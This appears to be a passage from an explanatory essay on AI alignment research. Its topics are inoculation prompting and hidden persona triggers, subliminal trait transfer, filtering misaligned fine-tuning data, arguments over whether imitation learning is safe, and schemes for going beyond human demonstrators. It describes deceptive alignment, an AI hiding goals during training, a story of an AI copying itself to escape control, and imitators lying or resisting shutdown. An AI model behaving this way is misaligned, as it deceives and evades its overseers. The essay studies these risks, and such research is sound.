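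Inoculation can also hide bad behavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But when they put that instruction back in the prompt, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes had this effect.

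Two changes to the training data weakened such triggers. When GPT-4.1 had trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers written by another model, the inoculation instruction made it misaligned 21.6 percent of the time. The rate was 11.6 percent when it had trained on wrong answers it wrote itself. Including written reasoning in the training data helped reduce DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic's RL included written reasoning and probably trained the model on its own answers, which may help explain its better results.

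*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the ordinary instruction with a specially trained label. This removed the trigger for cheating on coding tests in two of three models but failed on tasks involving sycophancy and insults.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

To write an inoculation instruction, developers need to know what is wrong with the training data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, can transfer a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. A typical experiment has four steps:

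1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Remove any answers that refer to cats.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, then ask about its favorite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to choose cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" More worryingly, a misaligned teacher can also pass on its misalignment.

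In the original experiments, the transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why a shared origin helps. Suppose that both start with the same weights and that training the teacher to love cats changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On the number task, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

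$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the task. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer guarantees this.

Transfer is more reliable between models with a shared origin, but it can happen without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. It also found transfer without low-rank adapters (LoRA), the small sets of added weights to which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had attributed the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained several generations of students on one another's outputs. A trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

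Most of these experiments involve simple preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such tests can't show whether the student has come to prefer cats or just tends to bring them up.

### What can filtering fix?

Removing bad examples helps. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75 percent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, so checking a model's internal activity might reveal a problem before it appears in the model's answers. They also found that training a misaligned model on little more than a hundred examples of secure code almost completely restored its good behavior.

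Such recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary tests can miss the misalignment that remains. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary prompts, but 22 percent of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. Even with only 5 percent insecure code, some misalignment remained on the template prompts. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples got through the filter won't know which prompts to test.

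A filter also needs a definition of a bad example. A filter that checks only the assistant's answers can't distinguish the insecure set from the educational set, so it would either keep both or throw away useful lessons about security. A filter for harmful content would probably keep the answers about out-of-tune recorders. Developers could add inoculation instructions only to the examples that a filter flags, but *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that bad examples the filter missed made the unwanted behavior appear in normal use at every error rate tested.

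Subliminal learning is even harder to filter, because the number lists don't mention the trait. Using an unrelated model as the teacher lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden trait passed to students that trained only on their own answers. The judge contributed only a score for each answer, so there was no text from the judge to filter.

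## Would a very capable imitator of humans be dangerous?

The misaligned models in the previous section learned from bad examples. Now suppose that the demonstrators are ordinary people, and that the learner copies them almost perfectly, including their skill at science, business and persuasion. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Their main argument has four steps:

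1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. A more advanced imitator imitates better, so it is less likely to fail this badly.

On this view, better training makes the system safer because it brings the copy closer to human behavior. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show carefully, at every step, how training could go wrong enough to cause one.

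Ordinary copying errors wouldn't cause a takeover, even though the inequality in the first section gave only weak guarantees about rare disasters. Taking over the world would require a great many decisions that no demonstrator would make, all serving the same plan. If a copy departed from human behavior at random in 1 percent of its decisions, the chance of 1,000 departures in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, and they would still have to fit together. The errors would therefore need a common cause. In most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer, the proposed cause is that some part of the system acquires a goal of its own and takes over the system's behavior.

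Cohen and Hutter paraphrased all six objections, and several of the originals make weaker claims or concern a different kind of system. They say that Paul Christiano considers his objection possibly rather than probably correct, and that the writer Gwern Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

### Could planning inside the imitator take over?

The oldest objection comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. It is about an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. People often suggested to Yudkowsky that an oracle would be safe because it wouldn't need goals. He replied that it needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what information to acquire, choose ways to solve problems and improve its own code. He claimed that making a safe oracle was a hard problem, not that it was impossible.

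Cohen and Hutter argue that predicting a person well may require the system to choose which thoughts to pursue, with the goal of predicting accurately. Because most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, the part of the system that makes these choices might seek that control, for example to run its predictions on more computers.

They reply that, to choose well, this part would need a model of what its choices do. In the simpler of two possible models, a choice affects only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the more complicated one, a choice can also affect the world outside the computer. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because no past choice had a visible effect outside the computer before the calculation ended. A learner that prefers simple explanations would therefore have no reason to give the more complicated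 model much weight.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a system must know a lot about Earth to predict people, including about the computer it runs on, this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. A planner also has to work out what would happen if it chose differently, which requires an extra rule linking each possible choice to the physical state of one particular machine. This rule makes the model more complicated.

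This reply is fairly convincing for a network that trains on fixed recordings. It is weaker for an agent that searches the web or runs programs while working out an answer, because such an agent has seen its choices affect things outside the calculation. Yudkowsky's oracle also gathered information and rewrote its own code. However, Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting the next word accurately is a short-term goal, and taking over the world would be a slow way to achieve it.

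In a 2023 tweet quoted by Cohen and Hutter, Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or planning has somewhere inside it "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter add a second premise, that such planning would identify gaining control over people as the best way to achieve its ends.

One reply to the worry that simulating human planning is dangerous is that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. Suppose the imitator simulates someone who is trying to get computers manufactured by sending emails and making payments. The planning part produces a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something enters those keystrokes. Planning could carry out the plan by itself only if the planning part were choosing among changes to its own computer's memory, which simulating a person doesn't require. Human planning also tends to be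 "a bit lazy", so simulating it doesn't require a planner that uses every available resource.

But Yudkowsky's tweet claimed only that an imitator would have this ability, which Cohen and Hutter don't dispute. If developers give an imitator an email account, the software around it will send whatever emails the simulated person would have sent. The imitator's plans then have effects, though they are the plans that person would make for their own purposes. Developers can also train the imitator further and direct its planning ability toward a different goal.

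The objection about deceptive alignment comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger and co-authors published in 2019. Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators runs as follows:

- The network contains a planner with a goal of its own, as well as the ability to predict human actions.
- The planner knows that training will change the network if it imitates badly.
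- To protect its goal, it makes the network imitate well during training.
- When people start using the network, the planner pursues its goal.

This network would score as well as an honest imitator during training. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples were RL agents, and that Hubinger and co-authors argued only that training could produce deception, not that it was likely to.

The first of their two replies is that the planner wouldn't naturally have the beliefs it needs. Training keeps a planner only if it helps predict human actions, and each prediction is finished before the next adjustment to the network. A planner could do this job without any beliefs about what happens afterward, and without regarding the adjusted network as itself.

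The other reply is that the planner couldn't protect itself from training. During training, its only useful job is to pass on a prediction that another part of the network has already computed, which requires no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or use its weights for something more useful. If the same weights do both the planning and other work, the planner should gradually degrade. Similarly, a network that has learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs will get worse at identifying artists if it then trains only on pictures.

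Cohen and Hutter say this is not a knockdown argument, since it depends on how the network is built. There is also a gap in the mathematics. Let g be the planner's decision, from 0 (block the prediction) to 1 (pass it on), L the loss and φ one of the planner's weights. Training adjusts φ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial \varphi}$$

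If the planner firmly decides to pass the prediction along in every training example, a small change in φ barely changes g, so the second factor is close to zero. For example, if g is the standard S-shaped function with an input of 20, its slope is about two billionths. The loss then hardly affects the planner. Other pressures, such as the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step, might still weaken it, so a useless planner would probably fade, but possibly very slowly.

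The reply about beliefs is also weaker for language models, because they learn from text by people who care about the distant future and from text that explains how developers train AI. A model that simulates such a person already represents lasting goals and the relevant facts. It would still need a reason to pursue those goals itself, and the objection contains no such reason.

### Could the learner explain human behavior wrongly?

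The other three objections start from the learner's explanation of its data. Two explanations can predict the same recordings but lead to different behavior later.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argued that because people plan, a flexible learner that imitates their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. The difference might be dangerous if, for example, a person plans only a limited time ahead but the learner infers a process without that limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and suggested that small errors might be harmless or that developers could choose models that are unlikely to plan.

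In Cohen and Hutter's version, the learner concludes that people act optimally, because "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". The best possible way usually involves gaining control over everyone, so the learner does that. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would quickly refute this explanation. Someone who would do anything to arrive at work on time might leave home hours early or tamper with the traffic lights, but the recordings show people doing neither.

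Suppose the unlimited planner would take each recorded action with 1 percent probability, while an accurate model of a person gives it 50 percent. Ten such actions favor the accurate model by 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, to 1. Cohen and Hutter argue that even if people did act optimally in a few situations, a model that used optimal planning in those situations and human planning everywhere else would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole data set.

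This answers the claim about optimal action better than it answers Krueger's own worry. A planner that looks 50 years ahead and one that looks ahead forever might choose the same actions in nearly all recorded situations. A neural network also doesn't weigh every explanation as a perfect statistician would. Krueger has suggested that it might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. That period matters mainly if developers deploy the network before it ends, since a network's outputs during ordinary behavior cloning affect only its own training.

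In Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a company trains an AI called HQU on games, programming and web navigation as well as text prediction. HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns against people in order to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. It assigns a probability of only 0.001 percent to being Clippy. But it also predicts that Clippy would take over the world and set its own reward as high as possible, so even this small chance adds a lot to its expected reward. HQU begins to act like Clippy, treats its own actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and soon hacks into another computer and copies itself there.

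Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this worry in which a model that imitates human text starts predicting text as if it were part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that the story hypothesis would explain the data worse than the truth, which is that people on Earth wrote the text. If a prompt deliberately began such a story, the model would continue it as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so their villains' actions would fail even if the documents they were writing were connected to the internet.

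The reply works for a pure imitator, but HQU is not one. A pure imitator that gave the Clippy idea a probability of 0.001 percent would write like Clippy about once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that maximizes expected reward multiplies the probability by the reward. If the possible reward for acting like Clippy were a million times the usual reward, the agent would act like Clippy every time, because the expected reward would be 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 times the usual one.

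One part of the story does apply to imitators. HQU treats its own actions as evidence of who it is, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. A language model that happens to write one line in a villain's voice may continue as a villain for the same reason. A human author's abilities would be enough for it to delete files or write a convincing fraudulent email.

Christiano's 2016 objection concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these. The beings could work out that someone might be using their universe to make predictions. They could then make its output match human behavior until the predictor relied on it, and insert a deliberate, harmful error at an important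 moment.

Cohen and Hutter argue that this explanation is too complicated to get much weight. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds that are important and open to manipulation. A program could pick a world from the same range without simulating any beings, and they argue that this program would be much simpler. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, they add, we should also believe that such beings are producing our own experiences.

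Christiano and Cohen debated this in 2021 in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano imagined a civilization that spends a billion billion years on the project. It could commit to the project with 1 percent probability, which would reduce the weight of its explanation by only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that the beings couldn't know how their universe produces its output. If 80 instructions control the output and each has three equally likely forms, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, so a guess would be right about once in 10³⁸ tries.

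Christiano replied that the beings could send their message through many channels at once, such as extreme physics experiments and giant structures, instead of having to pick one. He thought the output was far more likely to come from one of these channels than from the one particular camera on Earth that the honest explanation requires. The disagreement was not resolved. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that no program can compute the ideal predictor's weights exactly, so the beings couldn't, strictly speaking, simulate anyone using them.

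The debate matters little for present systems, because a neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, far too little to simulate a universe with a civilization in it. It would matter more for a future method that searched through a very large number of programs and ran them for a long time.

### Does predicting people take more than human ability?

Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen assumes that an imitator can't write a plan that no human could write. Yudkowsky (2023) gives a reason to doubt this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so training doesn't limit a model to human-level abilities.

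For example, someone might choose the primes 43 and 47, multiply them and write "2,021 = 43 × 47". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read "2,021 =" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. Similarly, a model predicting a scientist's report has to work out measurements that the scientist could copy from an instrument.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky said he was answering people who think an AI whose task is to imitate humans would have no use for abilities that humans lack. Christiano accepted in reply that such a model should think very differently from a human and become much smarter in the limit. But he argued that the training objective alone doesn't determine how the model does its most useful thinking. It might reason in its own way to predict what a person would say, or it might get its results by following a person's reasoning.

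Greater ability doesn't by itself make a model behave less like a person. A perfect predictor of someone who is bad at arithmetic would make that person's mistakes, even if it could do the sums correctly. But learning to predict text accurately does produce more than human ability when the model has to work out something the writer already knew. For example, someone can write "2,021 = 43 × 47" by multiplying the two factors first, but a model that reliably completes such lines from the left-hand side must be able to factor numbers. Similarly, a model that could predict true accounts of computer break-ins from their opening paragraphs would know a lot about breaking into computers.

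This weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim that the output would be harmless because human authors couldn't produce a working plan. It doesn't refute their main argument, since nobody has written a true account of a successful world takeover for a model to predict. It also provides the ability a hidden planner would need, but doesn't explain why one would develop.

### What would people do with unusual power?

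The first step of the main argument relies on history. After Vasco Grilo linked to the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter named Matthew agreed with its conclusion but called the reasoning weak. He pointed out that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to. History would look the same whether 1 percent or 50 percent of people would do it given the chance, so we can't infer from it which figure is right.

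Another commenter in the same discussion argued that most people's wants are limited, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks for $10 trillion, and that people usually gain power gradually. Matthew agreed that people value extra wealth less as they get richer, but he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance to keep and spend it. He thought imitators would be safe because they would lack godlike powers, not because they would have human motives.

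The second step of the argument doesn't depend on this dispute. Even a person who would be glad to rule the world would usually want other people to be in it. The argument that an imitator wouldn't cause extinction is therefore stronger than the argument that it wouldn't take over. Most of what we know about people is compatible with an imitator becoming a tyrant. Many rulers have seized a country and killed large numbers of its inhabitants, and an accurate copy of one of them might do the same.

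An imitator of many people will sometimes imitate the worst of them. Suppose one demonstrator in a million would cause mass deaths if he could. If the system imitates a newly chosen person in each of a billion conversations, it will imitate someone like this in about 1,000 of them. Such people already exist, but they mostly lack the means, and others stop them. Developers could reduce the problem by having the system imitate only a few carefully chosen people. They would then depend heavily on having chosen well, since every copy of a person would share that person's faults.

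Speed and numbers also matter. A million copies that each worked 100 times as fast as a person would do 100 million years of human work in a year. Even if each copy behaved exactly as a person would in its place, the group could do things that no individual could. Large groups of people with ordinary motives have conquered other countries. Copies of one person might also cooperate more readily than a million strangers. Cohen and Hutter's first step is about what a single human has done, so it hardly applies to a group of copies.

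Nobody in the demonstrations has been a program that others can pause, copy or delete. An imitator that learned it was such a program would have to extrapolate from them, and good performance on ordinary tasks wouldn't show how well it did so. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed would ask for help in such cases, but an ordinary language model continues without asking.

Some differences between a human and an imitator are permanent. A person can remember last month's meeting or walk over to a colleague's desk, and a program may be unable to do either. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match human behavior exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates that behavior. One obvious method is to maximize a similarity score, but this brings back some of the problems of maximization that imitation was supposed to avoid.

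### Good imitation of bad traits

An imitator can also do harm by copying people correctly. Bengio and co-authors argued in 2025 that imitation would reproduce human deception and self-preservation along with human skills. People lie to avoid punishment, and most would resist someone trying to kill them. If an imitator responds to the threat of shutdown as a person would to the threat of death, it may plead, lie or try to escape.

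More accurate training wouldn't remove these traits. Cohen and Hutter's argument gets stronger as the copy gets closer to its demonstrators, but the copy's lies also become more like the demonstrators' lies. The argument is only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out fraud, blackmail, sabotage or help with other people's crimes, all of which humans commit. An agent that copied itself to another computer to avoid deletion would be a serious failure for its developer, even if it wasn't trying to harm anyone.

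Most people behave well most of the time, partly because others can punish them. An imitator would learn to behave well too, but it might also learn people's tendency to behave worse when nobody is watching. Choosing honest people to imitate would help, though it is hard to find people whose honesty has been tested in the situations an AI will face. Any bad examples left in the training data could also cause emergent misalignment.

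### Does the argument apply to today's models?

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that learn by imitation. They consider RL agents that plan over the long term a serious threat, because developers train them to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". An RL agent could earn a higher reward by doing something no human would do, whereas an imitator would score worse for it.

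*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The 2025 argument for the safety of imitation therefore applies fairly directly to that base model and to a version fine-tuned only on human-written examples, but it doesn't apply directly to the finished model or to a student model distilled from it.

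The replies to the six objections are weaker for the same reason. A planner that would be useless for prediction may be useful for earning rewards over a long task, so training would strengthen it. An agent that learns by running programs has plenty of evidence that its actions affect the outside world. A pure imitator would hardly resemble Branwen's HQU, but a model that trains first on text and then on rewarded tasks would resemble it more.

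Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, restricting the spread of the agents without heavily burdening safer systems. A rule based on this distinction would exempt a base model but not the RL-trained model that a company builds from it. Regulators would also have to consider who can obtain the base model, since anyone with its weights and enough computing power could train it further with RL.

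## Can imitation stay safe when it must outdo its demonstrators?

Imitation is attractive because the copy stays close to people, but people also want AI systems to do things that nobody can do yet. Averaging can remove the blunders of weak chess players, but it stops helping once the demonstrators' mistakes no longer differ much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that imitation can't take a system far beyond people and that whatever does will be dangerous by default. He makes two claims:

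- A system trained to imitate people picks up what they know, but not the process by which they learn over months and years.
- A system that goes far beyond people has to get there by pursuing goals, which brings back the danger that imitation avoided.

### Can a system copy the process of learning?

AlphaZero is a program that learned board games by playing against itself and adjusting its network's weights after the games. In a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, another safety researcher, Byrnes used it to make his first claim testable:

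1. Train AlphaZero from scratch until its chess rating reaches 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and then stop.
2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the complete record of AlphaZero's improvement.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the record.

If AlphaZero had kept training for millions more games, it could have reached a rating of 3500, and a player rated 2500 would score about 0.3 percent against it. Byrnes is confident that the frozen copy would not get there. It could easily learn to play like any version of AlphaZero in the record. But to keep improving, it would have to work out how millions of further updates would change AlphaZero's network, without any change to its own weights. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually find AlphaZero's code and run it, but no real learner can search that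 widely.

Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, because plenty of people who know category theory have written about it. In his view, it can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to learn a field that nobody has invented yet.

Part of Byrnes's reason is how a transformer computes. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from the higher layers reach the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks however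 many notes it wrote, because its notes would be as unintelligible to it as the books each time it read them. A person would need weeks with the same books, but she could learn from them because her brain would change as she read.

One reader replied that a model's notes don't have to be as hard to read as a textbook. A model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, and the internal activity it stores while reading them could substitute for updated weights. RL could reward it for writing notes that help later. The reader agreed that imitation of people alone is unlikely to teach this, since people leave little written trace of how they learn.

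Gwern Branwen described how a language model could run something like AlphaZero's search in text. A Go position with an estimate of each move's value takes a few hundred tokens, so a 200,000-token prompt has room for about 200 positions, enough to examine 14 moves and 14 replies to each. The model could then improve its estimates for the original position and train on the result. Byrnes had no particular objection, but pointed out that this training changes the model's weights, and does so by its own method rather than by copying a demonstrator.

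Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He agreed that current systems would fail the AlphaZero test, but he expects future imitators to pass it if they have a chess simulator and can play about as many games as AlphaZero would. He also expects that whatever solves long-term learning for other AI systems will work for imitators, in which case imitators need not fall far behind those systems.

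There is little experimental evidence on whether a network that imitates a learner can surpass it. Several papers have trained networks on the recorded learning histories of RL agents, and some report that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes suggested cutting the recordings off before the agent reaches its best performance and checking whether the network goes further. He had read three of these papers and found no network that did. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it went on learning up to round 100. But that rule needs only counts and averages, so it is far easier to copy than millions of weight updates.

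A system's safety depends more on what its weight updates optimize than on whether we call it an imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If RL then trains it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Likewise, an imitator with a separate learning method added may keep little of what made it safe.

### Does going beyond people require goals?

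Byrnes makes his second claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Suppose an AI founds companies and runs them for years, or invents new sciences. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must be selecting the actions that work. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that work in practice. Either the system imitates people who succeed, or it searches for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism.

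He thinks that algorithms of the second kind turn mild objectives into extreme ones. If the objective rewards making a person happy, the search may settle on drugging them. If it penalizes lying, the system may learn only to avoid getting caught. He thinks language models have mostly avoided this because they get their abilities from imitating people who aren't ruthless. He therefore expects either that language models will stay mostly imitative and never reach superintelligence, so that developers eventually switch to another method, or that developers will find a way to push them far beyond human data, which would have to make them consequentialist.

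To support this, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would produce new sciences, as our ancestors did with no one to teach them. For the models to do so, there must be some way to select which of their new ideas to train on. If they keep whatever seems right, errors will accumulate. If they keep what works, training on results will gradually outweigh the original training on human text.

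A commenter answered that developers could keep training the models to have good character. If pretraining on human text counts as one unit and each year adds another unit of results-based training, pretraining is 10 percent of the total after 9 years and 1 percent after 99. If a tenth of each year's training is devoted to character instead, pretraining and character training together never fall below 10 percent. These shares don't determine which influence would prevail where they conflict. The commenter put the chance that good character would survive at more than half, but was less confident about superintelligence.

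Others doubt that there are only two explanations. People also learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an obvious case of pursuing a goal. An imitator might also copy the human way of pursuing goals, including the restraint that usually comes with it. Byrnes agrees that people pursue goals without being ruthless, but he credits this to evolved social instincts that nobody knows how to build into an AI.

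He argues persuasively that some test of success is needed, but less persuasively that danger follows from it. He does not object to ruthless optimization in a program that plays chess or designs chips. The danger depends on what the test rewards and on how much of the world the system can affect while trying to pass it.

### What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

Since Byrnes wrote in early 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the systems were not just searching for exceptions.

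These results are evidence against a low limit on what systems built from language models can discover. Byrnes had argued that such models use existing concepts well but are bad at inventing new ones, and that mathematicians had not yet seen them produce useful new ways of framing a subject. A proof alone doesn't settle that point, because a new combination of known ideas can sometimes solve an old problem. The results also aren't a test of the sealed box, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems, defined the terms and written the literature. Some also helped directly. Radar Digital reported in December that mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

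The results are even harder to interpret as evidence about imitation, because developers also train the leading models with RL. Byrnes attributes almost all of the models' ability to pretraining, and cites several papers that play down RL's contribution. A commenter objected that RL's share of training had grown since those papers appeared. If Byrnes is right about pretraining, imitation has achieved much more than he expected. If RL is what allowed the models to outdo people, the results fit his second claim, because outdoing people took optimization toward a goal.

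A fair test would give the same problems to a base model with no RL and allow it as many attempts as the finished system had. Even that would not be pure imitation if a program checked the proofs, because discarding failed attempts is a search for a particular outcome. A base model that finds a proof once in 22,000 attempts looks useless without a checker to discard the other 21,999.

Mathematics is also unusually safe for such a search. A formal proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds. No comparable check exists for running a company or advising a government, where a system could do well by misleading the people who judge it.

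### Copying a person who has help

Christiano proposed a way to go beyond people that keeps imitation as the training method. It is known as iterated distillation and amplification, and each round works as follows:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current AI model. The person splits each question into parts, gives the parts to the copies and combines their answers.
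2. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers of the person and the copies working together.
3. Copies of the new model become the helpers in the next round.

Suppose the first model imitates one unaided person, and each later model imitates a person helped by ten copies of the previous model. The second model then imitates the work of 11 people, and the third imitates the work of 111. After five rounds of adding helpers, a single answer stands in for the joint work of about 111,000 people. Each model is trained only to imitate a person with slightly better help than before, never to maximize a reward.

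The scheme assumes that people can break hard problems into parts that someone can handle without understanding the whole. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines a similar case in which a long line of capable adults who lived before linear algebra try to invent it, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the rest. He thinks they would fail however many there were, because learning the concepts in the earlier notes would take more than an hour. If he is right, some discoveries need one mind that keeps learning, rather than many helpers who each work briefly.

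Nobody has shown that errors stay under control from round to round either. If copying introduces a serious error into 1 percent of answers, and one undetected error among the ten helpers ruins the combined answer, then a person who catches 80 percent of the helpers' errors will see the error rate roughly double each round until most answers are wrong. A person who catches 95 percent keeps the rate near 2 percent. The scheme therefore needs people who catch more than nine in ten errors, even when the helpers know more than the people checking them. They would have to catch an even larger share if the helpers' errors were deliberate or if all the helpers made the same error.

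Wyeth's 2025 proposal, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, developed with Abram Demski, assumes that the person's adviser may be hostile. The extra ability comes from this adviser, which is trained separately and is slightly smarter than the person, whereas in Christiano's scheme it comes from many copies working together. A strict protocol limits what the adviser can say and how the person may use the advice. Developers then train a model to imitate the person and adviser together, and in the next round that model takes the person's place and works with a smarter adviser.

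One of Wyeth's examples shows how you could use advice without trusting the adviser. You can take $6, or gamble on one of ten puzzles picked at random. The gamble pays $10 if a certain binary digit of that puzzle's solution is 1. You can't solve the puzzles yourself, but you can easily check a solution.

- If the adviser shows you solutions to seven puzzles and all seven pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so you should take it.
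- If the adviser shows you only five that pay, it may be hiding the other five because they lose. The gamble is then worth as little as $5, so you should refuse.
- If you know that the other five are too hard even for the adviser, it can't have hidden them on purpose. You can treat each as an even chance, which makes the gamble worth $7.50, and take it.

The person has to be pessimistic only about things the adviser could have worked out. In the strictest version of the protocol, the adviser can only prove or disprove statements the person chose, and a program checks the proofs, so the adviser can mislead only by failing to answer.

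Wyeth says most of the mathematics remains to be done, including the design of the protocol itself. He would like a guarantee that advice doesn't make the person worse off on average by the person's own standards, so that nobody has to write human values down as a formula. The plan also needs a reliable way to tell that an adviser is only slightly smarter, and advisers from different rounds must not cooperate against the person. He guessed the plan would fail catastrophically about 25 percent of the time even if developers did everything right.

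He later came to doubt that it would work as a plan, though he still considers it a useful simplification for theory. The third answer in the puzzle example depends on knowing what the adviser can't compute. But a language model may have done an enormous amount of the relevant computation during pretraining, so limiting its computing time on a question doesn't establish which answers it can produce. Byrnes added that if imitation doesn't reproduce a person's ability to learn, the first copy is much less capable than the person, and later rounds may never make up the difference.

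### Holding RL close to an imitator

Frontier developers take a more direct route. They train an imitative base model with RL and use a KL penalty, measured in units called nats, to keep it close to its original behavior. If the base model shows some behavior with probability p, an agent that always shows it but otherwise acts like the base model pays

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

| How often the base model does it | Cost of always doing it |
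|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 2.3 nats |
| 1 time in 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 1 time in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 1 time in a million | 13.8 nats |
| 1 time in 485 million | 20 nats |

This is how such an agent can outdo its demonstrators. If the base model solves a problem once in 22,000 attempts, an agent with a budget of 10 nats can solve it every time. It can use the same budget to make an equally rare bad behavior certain. But if the base model never does something, the agent can't do it under any finite budget, which is why this penalty is attractive for safety.

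The problem is that the base model only approximates the people we trust, as Cohen and colleagues explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose that a trusted accountant would never forge an invoice, but the base model has too little data to be sure and gives forgery a probability of 0.1 percent. The KL divergence from the accountant to the base model is about 0.001 nats, so the model counts as an excellent imitation. An agent that always forges invoices is penalized only 6.9 nats for diverging from the base model, although its divergence from the accountant is infinite.

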